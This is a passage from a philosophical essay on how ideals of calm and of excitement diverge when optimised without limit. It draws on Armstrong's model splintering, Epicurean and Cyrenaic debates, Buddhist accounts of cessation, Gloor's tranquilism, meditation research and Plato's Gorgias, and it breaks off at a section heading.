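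Alexander does not conclude that happiness is meaningless, since everyone would agree that a millionaire with a loving family, who spends his days hiking and surfing, is happier than a prisoner in chronic pain. He imagines a child who learns the word by hearing her parents describe such people as happy or sad. The millionaire has a high opinion of his life and plenty of positive emotion, so she cannot tell from his example which of the two makes him happy. Later she compares a Finn who rates his life highly but feels little positive emotion with a Costa Rican who rates his life low but feels plenty. She will probably have an opinion about which is happier, but a child with the same lessons might have the opposite one. The two children could agree about almost everyone they met and never discover that they meant slightly different things by "happy".

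Armstrong's model splintering is a more formal version of this idea, which he set out in 2020. Armstrong, in *Generalised models*, a series of posts that opens with the one on splintering, treats a model of the world as having three parts:

- *F* is a set of features, such as the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas.
- *E* is a set of environments, the situations in which the model roughly works. For the simple gas laws these are ordinary temperatures and pressures.
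- *Q* is a set of probabilities that connect the features, so that someone who knows some of them can predict others.

A refinement is a new model that covers at least the same environments as an old one and improves on it in some way, such as accuracy. The simple gas laws treat all gases alike. The van der Waals equations refine them by adding a feature for the volume of the molecules themselves, which differs from gas to gas. Ignoring the new feature gives back the old description, so each situation in the old model corresponds to one or more in the new one.

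Trouble can start when someone has attached a value to the old features. Armstrong calls such a rule a reward function, *R*, and he calls a version of it for the refined model a refactoring, *R*\*. If *e*\* is a situation in the new model and *q*(*e*\*) is the same situation in the old model's terms, a refactoring has to satisfy:

*R*\*(*e*\*) = *R*(*q*(*e*\*))

The new rule must therefore give the old answer wherever the old model applied, but it can give any answer in situations the old model did not cover.

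Armstrong illustrates this with two kinds of object borrowed from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky: "rubes", which are red, smooth cubes that don't glow in the dark, and "bleggs", which are blue, furry eggs that do. Suppose someone who has seen only these objects gets one point for every red one. She could instead count the smooth objects, the cubes or the objects that don't glow, or she could count a quarter of a point for each of the four rube features an object has. All these rules give the same total as long as every object is a typical rube or blegg.

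Then a furry red cube turns up. The rule that counts red objects gives it one point, and the rule that counts smooth objects gives it none. Both rules are simple and fit every earlier case. Armstrong says that a reward function has splintered when its natural refactorings disagree like this.

In a more extreme example from Armstrong, a system gives one point for a cube, half a point for smoothness and half a point for not glowing, and subtracts a point for redness. A typical rube gets 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 1 and a typical blegg gets 0, the same scores they would get if the system simply counted red objects. But a red, furry, glowing egg would get −1, where simple counting gives +1. The system has the value of redness backwards, and no number of typical rubes and bleggs would reveal the mistake.

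The definition needs the word "natural" because without it, every reward function would splinter all the time. For example, a rule that counts every red object except one particular cube also fits the old cases, until that cube arrives. Armstrong therefore allows only reasonably simple refactorings, and he admits that this makes the definition vague. It also makes splintering a matter of degree.

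The idea applies fairly easily to calm and excitement, though they are not among Armstrong's examples. A child hears that her grandfather is happy. She sees that he is free of pain, has friends, sleeps well, laughs at dinner and looks forward to the village festival. His feelings are pleasant, sometimes lively and sometimes quiet. From people like him, she could learn that happiness is pleasantness at any level of arousal, pleasantness with plenty of excitement, or pleasantness with plenty of calm. By all three rules, the grandfather is happy and a lonely man with toothache is not.

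A mind designed for unbroken serenity would be like the furry red cube. It might be as happy as a mind can be by the first rule, missing something important by the second, and close to perfect by the third. The analogy isn't exact, because the rules always agree on typical rubes and bleggs. People already differ over calm and excitement when they choose tea or a holiday, so the meaning of "happy" may have begun to split a little even in ordinary cases.

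In *Reward splintering for AI design*, Armstrong describes happiness as a bundle of correlated features. The definition he starts from includes a sense of well-being, joy or contentment, without distinguishing between them. He then imagines an AI system that gets a reward whenever people click a button to say they are happy. The system notices that these people also smile. Its reward could now depend on clicks or on smiles, but the choice matters only when the two stop going together, because some people smile and leave without clicking, and some bored people click at random. By the same reasoning, people could know the difference between calm and excitement for centuries, and it could do little damage until someone could produce one without the other.

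In another of his cases, which may be closer still, a system has to make people happy and also enforce the law, but it meets these tasks only separately in training. When they eventually conflict, nothing in its training determines what it should do. People perhaps learn about happiness in a similar way. They call a child happy both at a funfair and when she is dozing in the car on the way home, without having to decide which of the two a whole life should consist of.

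Armstrong also says that further learning can bring features back together. The system in his example might realise that its programmers approve of both happy people and law enforcement, and use that approval to settle conflicts. Calm and excitement might also share something deeper, such as freedom from craving, which Gloor finds in both quiet contentment and flow. Splintering is therefore a risk when concepts are applied to new situations, but some concepts may survive.

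Armstrong predicts in passing that happiness, in the sense of pleasant feeling, will probably split into several concepts. He compares it with honour, which people in many cultures treated as a single thing but which turned out to cover reputation, chastity, vengeance and personal integrity, among much else. His main argument is that the happy people we know have friends, health, interesting thoughts, a continuing memory and a sense of who they are, and that there is no answer yet to whether someone without a continuing experience or a sense of identity would be happy. He thinks people will have to choose an answer, though not every choice is equally good, since a statue of a happy person is clearly not happy. His prediction is a plausible guess, but he supports it with examples rather than evidence.

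One reader of these posts objected that Armstrong conflates two events, a change in a model of the world and an encounter with an unfamiliar case. A program that has seen only black cats and white dogs, and has learned to sort them by colour, will misclassify a white cat even though its model of the world has not changed. The reader wanted to reserve "splintering" for changes in the model itself. For happiness, unfamiliar cases seem more dangerous than changes in the model. Psychologists refined the ordinary concept when they separated valence from arousal, but this caused no crisis because people went on living much as before. Someone who had never heard of the distinction could still meet a permanently serene mind and call it happy out of habit.

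Another reader doubted that the natural extension of a rule is always the right one. A factory that sorts rubes from bleggs might keep one of each in a display case for visitors, and the sorting machine should leave those two alone even though the exception looks arbitrary. The right account of happiness could also have exceptions like this. If so, two simple rules might disagree about a strange life because both are wrong.

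A comment on *Reward splintering for AI design* suggests that some conflicts of this kind can arise in familiar situations. It gives the example of something that is an 84 percent match for a desirable feature and a 52 percent match for an undesirable one. A peaceful but slightly dull retirement could be like that. People weigh up such things all the time, so a mixed verdict on a life does not prove that the concept has splintered.

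### Second-best or terrible?

Alexander comes to doubt that "tails coming apart" is the right picture. People with a very strong grip still have fairly strong arms, but when he pushes moral theories to their limits, he gets results that rival theories would rank nowhere near the top. Someone who wanted only to maximise pleasure might turn all the matter in the universe into nervous tissue that feels euphoria. He writes that this would be an abomination from a religious point of view, not "just the second-best outcome".

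He prefers to illustrate this with a map of the San Francisco Bay Area's train lines. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland the lines share a route, so a passenger can take whichever train comes first. After that, the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. A passenger who has travelled only on the shared section might think that "take the Red Line" and "take the Green Line" are the same instruction.

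Alexander says he doesn't know how to describe this pattern mathematically. The example of trouble and arousal is one simple way to model it, since the two scores rise together while there is trouble to remove and move in opposite directions afterwards. The map also fits splintering, because nothing in the passenger's experience showed her which line she was supposed to follow. But Alexander's argument is about whole moral theories and relies on how repellent their extreme conclusions seem. Calm and excitement may be closer to each other than a universe full of euphoric tissue is to a life of prayer.

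He adds that the conflict can exist within one person. His own moral sense tells him to follow all the lines at once, which is easy while they share a route but impossible after they split, so both destinations seem awful to him. One reader asked why he would feel disgust rather than indifference if he had no settled moral system for such cases. Another replied that people can react strongly and immediately without a considered judgement. Many people want a lot of both calm and excitement, and they might dislike a life at either extreme.

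One test is to ask someone who holds one ideal to compare the best possible outcome by the other with a good ordinary life, such as that of Oishi's father on his farm. If imperfect correlation is the whole explanation and the tails are light, she should prefer the extreme outcome to the farm, even though she can think of something better still. If the improvements that both ideals value run out, she should at first prefer moderately optimised lives to ordinary ones, while optimisation is mostly removing troubles. As the optimisation continues, her opinion should fall, and she may eventually prefer the farm.

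Splintering should instead produce disagreement among people who hold the *same* ideal, and it does not predict any one person's answer. Two people who love excitement, and who have agreed about every holiday and career they discussed, might give opposite verdicts on a mind that never stops being elated. One of them might change her verdict when someone describes the case differently. This disagreement would be weak evidence of splintering on its own, because people may be bad at imagining lives that nobody has lived.

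More than one of these explanations could be true, and people who hold one ideal might not react to the other's extreme as strongly as the reverse. Someone who loves excitement might find endless serenity only dull, while someone who loves calm might find endless elation unbearable.

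## What does the calm ideal become when it is pursued without limit?

Someone who can design minds could follow the instruction "make this one as calm as possible" in very different ways. She might build a mind that gardens, argues with its friends and never gets upset. She might build one that does nothing and feels as if it were lying in a warm bath. She might also switch the mind off, because nothing could disturb it then.

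A person whose ideal is excitement would probably find the gardener tame and the bather dull, but she might still agree that both are happy. She could hardly say the same of the switched-off mind. How far the two ideals diverge therefore depends on which of these three the calm ideal leads to, and people who praise calm have disagreed about that for more than two thousand years. Most of them deny that they are recommending a switched-off mind, but it is not obvious what in their views rules it out.

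### A pleasure with a ceiling

Epicurus says in *Principal Doctrines*, a collection of forty short sayings, that pleasure is as great as it can be once all pain has gone. People can therefore have enough calm, contrary to the assumption in the example of trouble and arousal. The eighteenth saying applies this to the body, where pleasure can vary but not increase once the pain of want has gone. After bread has ended a hungry man's hunger, cheese would give him a different pleasure but not a greater one. Mental pleasure reaches its limit when a person thinks through what frightens her most, which Epicurus thought was mainly the heavens, death and pain.

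Epicurus also holds that an infinite life would contain no more pleasure than a finite one, if people measure the limits of pleasure by reason.

Unlimited power is almost useless to an Epicurean, because once her pain and fear have gone, a designer of minds can offer her only variety. She doesn't need to be rich either, since Epicurus thought that the wealth nature requires is limited and easy to get.

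Epicurus thought there was a limit to how pleasant life can be, but he also wanted people to be safe from losing what they had, and the limit doesn't apply to safety. He counted any means of getting protection from other people as a natural good. His own advice was mild: make friends, live quietly away from the crowd, and avoid people who cannot be won over. But a risk of disturbance can always be made smaller, and a very powerful person who cared only about staying undisturbed might act against her neighbours rather than just avoid them. Epicurus's partial answer is that someone who secretly breaks a community's rules can never be sure that nobody will find out, though this is less likely to restrain someone who has nobody left to fear.

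### What is left when the pain has gone?

Epicurus called the painless state a pleasure, and scholars still argue about what he meant. An ancient account of his life, copied on EpicureanFriends, a forum for his admirers, quotes a line from one of his lost books that describes peace of mind and freedom from pain as pleasures of rest, and joy and delight as pleasures of motion. Scholars call these static and kinetic pleasure.

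Knutsson (2019), who defends a view inspired by Epicurus, summarises four readings of the distinction:

- Julia Annas takes them to be two kinds of pleasure. People feel kinetic pleasure while a lack is going away, and static pleasure is the state of functioning normally with no pain or trouble in the way.
- John Cooper thinks there is one feeling of pleasure that arises in two kinds of circumstance. Waking awareness always has some pleasant or unpleasant tone, so a healthy, undisturbed person who is awake feels pleasure.
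- Jeffrey Purinton thinks that painlessness on its own feels neither pleasant nor painful. It is good without feeling good.
- Phillip Mitsis suggests that static pleasure may be how it feels to hold certain beliefs, for example that death is nothing to fear.

At the extreme, these readings differ in how clearly they separate the highest pleasure from unconsciousness. On Cooper's reading, a person has to be awake to enjoy the highest pleasure, so she would lose it if she were made unconscious. Mitsis's reading also requires her to understand something about the world, and Annas's requires a life in which she can do what human beings normally do. The difference is smaller on Purinton's reading, where painlessness has no pleasant feel that unconsciousness would lack. Even so, he thinks an Epicurean has reason to take a kinetic pleasure whenever it doesn't reduce her tranquillity, which she can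 do only while conscious.

Epicurus's remark about death fits the calm ideal at its extreme fairly well. He says that death is nothing to us because whatever has no feeling is nothing to us. This is a reason not to fear death, but not a reason to seek it.

Some modern admirers of Epicurus deny that he preferred calm at all. Epicurus Today's *Tracing the Plague Of "Tranquilism" In Epicurean Philosophy To Its Sources* uses "tranquilism" to mean the reading that puts tranquillity above other pleasures, not Gloor's theory. It argues that "pleasure" and "absence of pain" were two names for one thing, and that religious writers of the seventeenth century ranked calm above joy to make Epicurus respectable. The article is a polemic that compares its opponents to carriers of a disease, so its history needs some caution, but Epicurus did count joy and delight as pleasures. If the article is right,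 a thrilled person who is free of pain is as well off as a serene one, and Epicurus hardly belongs among the advocates of calm.

### The sleeper and the corpse

The Cyrenaics thought Epicurus was wrong to call the absence of pain a pleasure. According to Diogenes Laertius's *Vitae philosophorum* (1925 edition), an ancient collection of lives of the philosophers, they held that pleasure and pain both consist in motion. They compared someone in the condition between the two, feeling neither, to a person asleep.

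Anniceris led a later branch of the school, and his followers called the removal of pain "the condition of a dead man", according to the early Christian writer Clement of Alexandria. In Plato's *Gorgias*, Callicles similarly compares people who want nothing to stones.

The comparison with a sleeper rests on the Cyrenaics' view that nothing feels good if nothing stirs. The Annicerians had a different reason. According to Clement, they said that people also rejoice in company and honours, whereas Epicurus traced all the soul's joy back to earlier sensations. This is a little unfair to Epicurus, who called friendship by far the most important means to a happy life. But if friends matter only because they keep fear away, a pill that kept fear away would do as well.

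In Book I of Cicero's dialogue *About the Ends of Goods and Evils* (45 BCE), a young Epicurean called Torquatus argues that the absence of pain is the highest form of pleasure. Cicero attacks this view in Book II. He asks whether a thirsty man's pleasure in drinking is the same as the pleasure of having no thirst left. Torquatus replies that they differ in kind, since one is in motion and the other is stable. Cicero then asks why such different things should have the same name. He thinks there are plainly three conditions: pleasure, pain and neither.

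Cicero also uses an Epicurean argument against the Epicureans. They pointed out that newborn creatures seek pleasure and avoid pain before anyone can corrupt them. Cicero answers that babies seek pleasures that stir them, and that the mere absence of pain could not move them to act, so their behavior is poor evidence that painlessness is the ideal.

Torquatus's main reply is that no neutral condition exists, because anyone who is aware of her own condition must be either in pleasure or in pain. This would handle the cases of the sleeper and the corpse, since neither is aware of anything. But the claim looks false, because a person sitting in a waiting room may feel nothing much.

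The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, whom Gloor quotes in a note to *Tranquilism*, suspects that the states people report as neutral are often slightly unpleasant, with some faint boredom, worry or bodily discomfort that they have stopped noticing. This could help Torquatus. If Metzinger is right, people who find the idea of painlessness bland may be thinking of these mildly unpleasant states, and may hardly ever have experienced painlessness itself. But an Epicurean could then explain away any dull calm by saying that it wasn't pure enough.

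According to Annas, Epicurus would have said that people expect a positive thrill from life because society has given them false beliefs about what they need. Knutsson finds this unconvincing because many people have thought critically about pleasure and still disagree with Epicurus.

Knutsson's own defence starts from Cooper's observation that many exciting pleasures come mixed with stress or frustrated desire. He suggests that the stress grows as such a pleasure becomes more intense, so the state gets no better. Some kinetic pleasures on Cooper's list seem free of stress, such as music, gardening and talking with friends. Knutsson reclassifies these as static pleasures, because people absorbed in them forget their worries. His defence therefore succeeds partly by relabelling, since any excitement that turned out to be stress-free would count as calm. However, the reclassification does make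 the best life a busy one that still includes gardening and friends.

Some Cyrenaics also made the absence of pain their goal. Hegesias led another branch of the school at about the time of Epicurus, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Cyrenaics*. His followers still judged things by pleasure and pain, but they thought happiness was impossible because the body suffers, the soul suffers with it, and fortune keeps disappointing people. Diogenes Laertius reports that they concluded a wise person should aim to live without pain of body or mind, and that life itself was a matter of indifference to him. In the translation on Perseus, a digital library of classical texts, Hegesias is "the advocate of suicide". He reached this position with roughly the same values as other Cyrenaics but a much gloomier view of the facts.

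### Happiness where nothing is felt

In Buddhist texts, the calm ideal can end in a state where nothing is felt. In *Unbinding*, a short discourse from the *Aṅguttara Nikāya*, a collection of early Buddhist teachings, the Buddha's disciple Sāriputta tells some monks that unbinding (*nibbāna* in Pali, better known as nirvana) is pleasant. A monk named Udāyin asks what pleasure there can be where nothing is felt, and Sāriputta answers that the absence of feeling is itself the pleasure. The dhamma.gift translation has "happiness" instead of "pleasure".

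Sāriputta supports his answer by going through nine stages of meditation. In the first *jhāna*, or absorption, a monk has withdrawn from sensual pleasures and feels rapture. If thoughts of those pleasures come back, they trouble him as pain would trouble a healthy person. In the second he has stopped deliberate thinking, so thinking now disturbs him. In the third his rapture has faded, and its return would disturb him. By the fourth he has left both pleasure and pain behind, and even attending to his own equanimity is an affliction. The next four stages are still more rarefied, from infinite space to a condition that is neither perception nor its absence. The ninth is cessation, in which perception and feeling stop, and it is the only stage for which Sāriputta names nothing that can still trouble the monk.

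Rapture is part of the reward in the first two stages and a nuisance in the third. By this reasoning, someone who loves excitement has found an early good and stopped there, rather than pursuing a rival one.

But she could accept all the earlier comparisons and still reject the last, because the monk is present to find each new quiet a relief until cessation, when nobody is present. A man who is happier each time his neighbour turns the radio down a little would not necessarily be happiest deaf. Similarly, the monk's relief at each earlier step doesn't show that he would be happiest in cessation.

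Many Buddhists would say that this misreads the goal. In Sāriputta's account, the monk who enters cessation also sees with discernment, and his "effluents", the mental taints that keep him bound, come to an end. The same pairing appears in Reading Faithfully's *Aṅguttara Nikāya 9.47*, translated by the monk Bhikkhu Sujato, where extinguishment becomes apparent in the present life once the meditator has seen with wisdom and his defilements have ended. On this reading, the stop in feeling matters because of the understanding that comes with it, and someone has to be there to understand. In another discourse, translated on Access to Insight, Sāriputta recalls a deep concentration that does not sound like unconsciousness. He perceived neither this world nor the next, but he still had perceptions, all of them of unbinding, which followed one another like flames in a woodchip fire.

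Other readers reject the idea of a special experience beyond the ordinary ones. The essay *Is the cessation of the senses "experienced"?*, on a forum for students of early Buddhist texts, argues that these texts limit experience to the six senses (the mind is the sixth) and describe extinguishment, or nirvana, as a condition in which nothing is experienced. Tan's commentary on Sāriputta's exchange with Udāyin, *Navaka Nibbāna Sutta*, similarly paraphrases Sāriputta as saying that nirvana is true happiness because it has no feeling.

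Part of the disagreement may come from using "nirvana" for two conditions. Tan's *The Discourse on Nirvana Here and Now* distinguishes the nirvana of a living *arhat*, a fully awakened person, from what happens when the arhat dies. The living arhat has no defilements left but still sees, hears and thinks. At death, feeling, perception and consciousness stop arising, and Tan compares this to a fire that has gone out, about which there is nothing more to say. A designer who wanted to copy the living arhat would build a serene mind, but copying the condition after death would mean building nothing.

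Belief in rebirth is a large part of what distinguishes awakening from death in Buddhism. For someone who expects to be reborn, dying changes little, and only awakening ends suffering. Baker's *Is Buddhism without rebirth ‘nihilism with a happy face’?* takes its title from a monk's description of what Buddhism becomes without this belief. The paper also discusses the philosopher Jan Westerhoff's argument that without rebirth, death alone would achieve the Buddhist goal of ending suffering.

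Baker replies that this conclusion needs a premise Buddhists can reject, that any flaw in an experience makes it worse than nothing. Buddhists hold that all unawakened experience is *duḥkha*, meaning painful or in some way unsatisfactory. Baker imagines someone walking by a lake as sunlight breaks through the clouds. Part of her mind may want the colours a little brighter, she cannot make the view last, and everyone she loves will die. Baker thinks her experience is unsatisfactory in these ways but still good overall, just as a great novel with one misprint is still a great novel. He holds this view even though he is willing to grant, from a Buddhist perspective, that human welfare so far has been negative in total.

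This reply holds only if the walk has something good in it besides the absence of flaws. If an experience can be no better than flawless, then by the same standard a novel with one misprint is worse than a blank book.

### Can someone without craving still do anything?

Fink (2013), in *Better to Be a Renunciant*, argues that freedom from craving need not make people inert. If it did, the living arhat would be hard to distinguish from the mind in the warm bath. Fink thinks that satisfying a craving only fills a gap, much as recovering from an illness only restores health. Nobody should hit her hand with a hammer to enjoy the relief when the pain stops, and by the same reasoning, people are no better off for having had a craving and satisfied it.

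But Fink separates satisfying a craving from enjoying something. A person can enjoy a meal, a piece of music or an afternoon with friends without having longed for it beforehand, and Fink thinks those enjoyments are pleasant in their own right. A person can also act without clinging to the result, as when she sets out on a walk with a destination in mind but doesn't mind much if she never gets there.

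Buddhist tradition has many examples of busy people of this kind. The Buddha is said to have taught for decades after his awakening, and followers of Mahāyāna Buddhism admire *bodhisattvas*, who devote themselves to freeing other beings from suffering. Gloor's distinction between cravings and goals helps explain them. A nurse might work through a crowded ward all night because she wants her patients to recover, without ever needing her own experience to be different.

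But the absence of craving does not supply the goal, because a mind that wanted nothing for anyone would be as free of craving as the nurse. Compassion has to come from somewhere else, such as the belief that other beings' suffering matters. A designer told only to eliminate craving would have no reason to include compassion, and might well leave it out, because a mind that cares about others has more to be upset about.

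### From no craving to no one

Gloor's tranquilism shows most clearly how a calm ideal can lead to the off switch, because he works through the steps himself. His scale for experiences has a top but no positive half. In symbols, with the strength of a craving never less than zero:

value of a moment = −(strength of craving in it)

The best possible value is 0. Ecstasy that crowds out every craving scores 0, the same as quiet contentment. In Gloor's example, people may prefer pizza to potatoes when they compare the two, but someone absorbed in her potatoes and not thinking of pizza lacks nothing at that moment. Hedonists, who value experiences by how pleasant they are, would say the pizza eater's moment is better even if the potato eater never notices the difference.

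The calm ideal can also be extended to unconsciousness. Gloor admits that his definition doesn't directly cover it, since the definition applies only to experiences, but he calls the extension straightforward. If something is a problem only when someone experiences it as one, then dreamless sleep and death contain no problems, and he ranks them with the best experiences. This also defends Epicurus against the objection that death is bad because it deprives people of good experiences. For a tranquilist, no experience is good in itself, so death doesn't deprive anyone of intrinsically good experiences.

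A tranquilist could refuse the extension and say that unconsciousness has no value, high or low. This would change little for anyone who finds the value of a life or a world by adding up its moments, because a perfect moment adds 0 to the total, the same as leaving that moment out.

Adding up cravings across whole worlds gives the following results:

| World | Total |
|---|---|
| Nobody exists | 0 |
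| Ten billion minds, none of which ever has a craving | 0 |
| Ten billion ecstatic minds and one with a headache | below 0 |

The empty world ranks above the one with the headache. Gloor accepts a version of this, that in a sense an empty world is better than one with many happy beings and a few suffering ones. He does not say that an empty world is better than a world of perfectly serene minds, and the two tie in the table.

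However, any risk of craving breaks the tie. Suppose each of the ten billion serene minds has a one-in-a-million chance of a single hour of craving in a given year. On average, that adds up to 10,000 hours of craving a year, while the empty world has none. Anyone who optimised strongly for the absence of craving, and could never be certain that her minds would stay serene, would have a reason to make no minds at all. She could reach this conclusion without disliking serenity, because serenity is never worth more than zero and so cannot make up for the risk.

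Gloor does not have to accept every conclusion of tranquilism, because he treats it as a view about the value of experiences and not as a complete moral theory. People also have goals, including staying alive, and he allows that these can outweigh what tranquilism implies, either because goals matter in themselves or because people with different goals need to cooperate. He acknowledges that tranquilism alone gives a counterintuitive answer about killing happy people to prevent small amounts of suffering.

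This protects people who already exist better than it protects future ones. Gloor thinks tranquilism may be especially relevant to the creation of new beings, who have no goals yet to frustrate. In his view, not being born is not a problem for anyone, and creating happy beings is never valuable in itself. If someone had the power to decide how many minds there will be, the goals of existing people would be the main reason left to create any. Those goals might be enough if existing people want descendants.

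One objection to tranquilism is that it leaves out the best moments of life. Gloor considers several, including holding one's newborn child for the first time and winning a world championship after years of training. These seem better than contentedly eating a plate of potatoes. Gloor answers that much of their appeal comes from what they mean within a life. The same feelings would seem far less impressive if someone produced them with false memories and trickery. And if people value the achievement itself, they value something outside experience, which is compatible with tranquilism.

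The false-memory test also counts against calm. A father who is serene because someone has drugged him into forgetting that his daughter is ill does not seem well off either. So the test is good evidence that people care about more than experience, but weaker evidence that ecstasy is no better than contentment as an experience. Many people would probably still choose the fake championship over the fake potatoes. Gloor could reply that they are comparing the two moments from the outside, and that neither feels lacking to the person living it. The basic disagreement is then over whether one moment can be worse than another even if nothing in it feels lacking.

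Gloor suggests that temperament may influence which side people take. Readers of an early draft objected that looking forward to a holiday can be a delight. He doesn't count this as craving, since the person already feels good. But he concedes that people who are often driven by happy anticipation, or who rarely have strong cravings, may be less drawn to his theory.

### Which premises lead where

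When a calm ideal is pursued without limit, whether any mental life remains depends mostly on whether the ideal requires something to be present or only requires something to be absent.

| What the ideal asks for | Further premise | What it leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet, pleasant feeling | Nothing else matters | A contented mind that does nothing |
| No pain or distress | Waking life without pain is itself pleasant | A serene mind, active or not |
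| No craving | Some goals matter too, such as helping others | A serene, active mind |
| No craving | Nothing else matters, and some risk of craving always remains | No experience at all |

If calm means pleasant relaxation, pursuing it without limit does not lead to unconsciousness, because an unconscious mind has no pleasant feelings. This is less certain if Watson and Tellegen were right that relaxation is mostly what remains when distress has gone, because unconsciousness also removes distress. If calm means equanimity, pursuing it cannot lead to unconsciousness either, since a mind must have some feelings to be even-minded about them. But almost any feelings will do, so equanimity gives a designer very little guidance about what else to include.

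The activity in the table never comes from calm alone. Knutsson's gardener, Fink's walker and the nurse on her ward all have interests or goals that the absence of disturbance does not supply. People who live among friends and have work to do can take such interests and goals for granted, and may never notice that their ideal of calm doesn't include them.

Splintering should produce disagreement among people who hold the same ideal, and advocates of calm do disagree about the blank. Torquatus would call it a failure, because nobody is there to enjoy the absence of pain. A strict tranquilist would say nothing could be better. This disagreement is imperfect evidence for splintering, because the two hold different doctrines, but they would have given similar advice to an anxious or greedy neighbour.

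### What advanced meditators can tell us

A few people say they have experienced something close to the blank and come back. *Cessations of consciousness in meditation* (2023), by Laukkonen, Sacchet and colleagues, is a review with some preliminary data from two laboratories. It describes meditators who report a total absence of consciousness, in some cases for as long as seven days. Reportedly, nobody can wake them during the longer form. Afterwards they report sudden clarity and openness, and sometimes insights.

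Chowdhury, Sacchet and colleagues (2023) recorded the brain activity of one such person, who had meditated for more than 23,000 hours. He reported 37 cessations over 29 sessions. The power of his alpha waves, a brain rhythm of roughly ten cycles a second, began to fall about 40 seconds before each cessation and was lowest just after it. His reports therefore coincided with a measurable change in brain activity, but the recordings cannot show whether he had no experience during a cessation or had one and did not remember it.

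Meditators' reports of cessation also cannot show that the gap in consciousness was good. Any benefit they report is a benefit to the person who wakes up, and clarity afterwards is what we would expect if cessation were valuable for its effects on later life. If the gap were valuable in itself, a longer one would presumably be no worse, and neither would one that never ended, which nobody could report on.

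People who have spent 23,000 hours meditating are unusual judges of calm. In the experiment Tsai describes, eight weeks of meditation were enough to make beginners value calm more. Someone who practises for decades may come to see what calm is worth, or may come to want what the practice provides, and her praise of calm would sound much the same in either case.

Intensive meditation also seems to blunt some people's feelings. For *The varieties of contemplative experience*, Lindahl and colleagues (2017) interviewed about 60 Western Buddhist meditators about difficult or unexpected effects of meditation. Some described flattened emotions, and some had lost enjoyment or motivation. The researchers were looking for people with such experiences, so the interviews cannot show how common they are. In experiments by Hafenbrack and Vohs (2018), a short mindfulness exercise made people less motivated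 to do ordinary tasks, but they did them no worse. This is some reassurance that calmer people can still do their work well, though a brief exercise may not have the same effects as a permanent change of mind.

A person can lose motivation without becoming free of craving. Gloor points out that a depressed person may be too apathetic to do anything and still badly want to feel different, which Gloor defines as a craving. A meditator who misses his old enthusiasm has a craving too. If he doesn't miss it, then according to tranquilism nothing is wrong with how he feels, but someone who loves excitement would think he had lost a great deal. Even a perfectly detailed description of his state wouldn't settle which view is right.

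## What does the excitement ideal become when it is pursued without limit?

Excitement requires consciousness, so a designer who wanted as much excitement as possible would have to make at least one mind and keep it awake for a while. She would also have to decide what kind of excitement to produce and how to count it, and different choices would lead to minds with little in common. Plato had two characters argue over a version of this problem about 2,400 years ago.

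### The leaking jars

In *Gorgias* (Perseus translation), Socrates tries to persuade Callicles, who thinks people should let their appetites grow, that an orderly life is happier than a greedy one. He starts with a fable that compares the desiring part of the soul to a leaky jar, which the thoughtless spend the afterlife trying to fill with a sieve. When this fails to move Callicles, Socrates describes two men who own jars of wine, honey and milk, all scarce and hard to get. One man has sound jars and can stop worrying once he has filled them. The other has leaky jars and must refill them night and day or suffer extreme distress.

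In Plato's *Gorgias* (1925 translation), Callicles answers this story by saying that a man who has had his fill lives like a stone, with no more joy or pain, and that a pleasant life consists in "the largest possible amount of inflow". Socrates replies that a large inflow needs a large outflow. He compares such a life to that of a plover, a bird that people believed drank water and then ejected it. He also asks whether a man with an itch could live happily by scratching it for ever. Callicles calls him a stump-orator but agrees that such a man could.

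Both men are attacking the other's ideal at its extreme. Callicles has no quarrel with a quiet evening, and Socrates has none with a good dinner. Socrates is also right about the arithmetic, since whatever flows into a jar either stays there or flows out again:

inflow = outflow + rise in level

A sound ten-litre jar can hold only ten litres, but one that leaks a litre an hour can take another 24 litres every day. Someone who wanted to pour in as much as possible should therefore make the holes bigger. Later in the dialogue, Socrates adds that thirst is painful and that the pleasure of drinking stops when the thirst does. If every pleasure worked like this, a person could have endless pleasure only if their desire never ended.

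Still, Socrates tells the story in the calm man's favour. His jars are full of wine and honey, so he seems to have good things as well as an absence of trouble. The other man has to work hard and suffers whenever he stops. A powerful designer could give him all the wine he wanted without the work or the suffering, but she could not remove the outflow as long as pleasure consists in filling.

Socrates then moves from scratching to the life of catamites, and Callicles asks Socrates if he isn't ashamed to bring up such things. This example relies on Athenian contempt for men who took the passive part in sex with other men, so it is a poor argument today. But Callicles' discomfort suggests he doesn't judge lives by inflow alone. The man with the itch is a better example because his life is full of intense relief and has nothing shameful in it, yet most people who love excitement would not want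 it.

### Four things to maximise

Callicles wants the largest possible amount, which for someone who loves excitement could mean the highest peak, the most peaks, the greatest total over time or the most novelty. The next table compares four invented ten-day lives. Each day has an excitement score of 0 or more, and a score above 50 counts as a peak.

| Life | Excitement on each day | Highest score | Peaks | Total | Different experiences |
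|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One summit | 1 for nine days, then 100 | 100 | 1 | 109 | 2 |
| Repeated thrill | 60 and 0 on alternate days | 60 | 5 | 300 | 2 |
| Steady buzz | 45 every day, from the same activity | 45 | 0 | 450 | 1 |
| Exploration | 20 every day, from something new | 20 | 0 | 200 | 10 |

Each life ranks first on one measure and poorly on at least one other. This conflict is easy to miss in ordinary life, because a month of travel in a new country usually scores higher on all four measures than a month at the office.

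A designer who cared only about the highest peak of excitement would put all her resources into one moment in one mind. She would not care how long the moment lasted, what the mind went through beforehand, or whether the mind survived it. Her world could be empty for almost all its history, much like that of a strict tranquilist who wanted to avoid any risk of craving.

To maximise the number of peaks, she would first need a rule for counting them. If a peak is a rise above 50 followed by a fall, a century of unbroken ecstasy counts as one peak, and she would get more peaks by interrupting it. Alternating a minute above 50 with a minute below gives 720 peaks a day, and alternating every second gives 43,200. None of these peaks has to go higher than 51, and the resulting life is very close to that of the man with the itch.

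The total has a different problem. The world with the most total excitement might be one where nobody is ever thrilled, because an hour at 60 counts the same as sixty hours at 1. If the designer can also choose how many minds there are, a billion minds at 1 have a total of a billion, while ten million minds at 50 have a total of only 500 million.

Novelty could mean that experiences feel new or that they are new. If they only have to feel new, the designer can erase a mind's memory every few minutes and let it ride the same roller coaster over and over, each time as if it were the first. If they have to differ from each other, the mind will eventually have tried most of the exciting ones and will turn to dull, quiet and painful ones, including a few years in a monastery. Of the four measures, only novelty would lead someone who loved excitement to seek out calm, and she would leave as soon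 as she had learned what it was like.

### Maslow's peaks and Bostrom's letter

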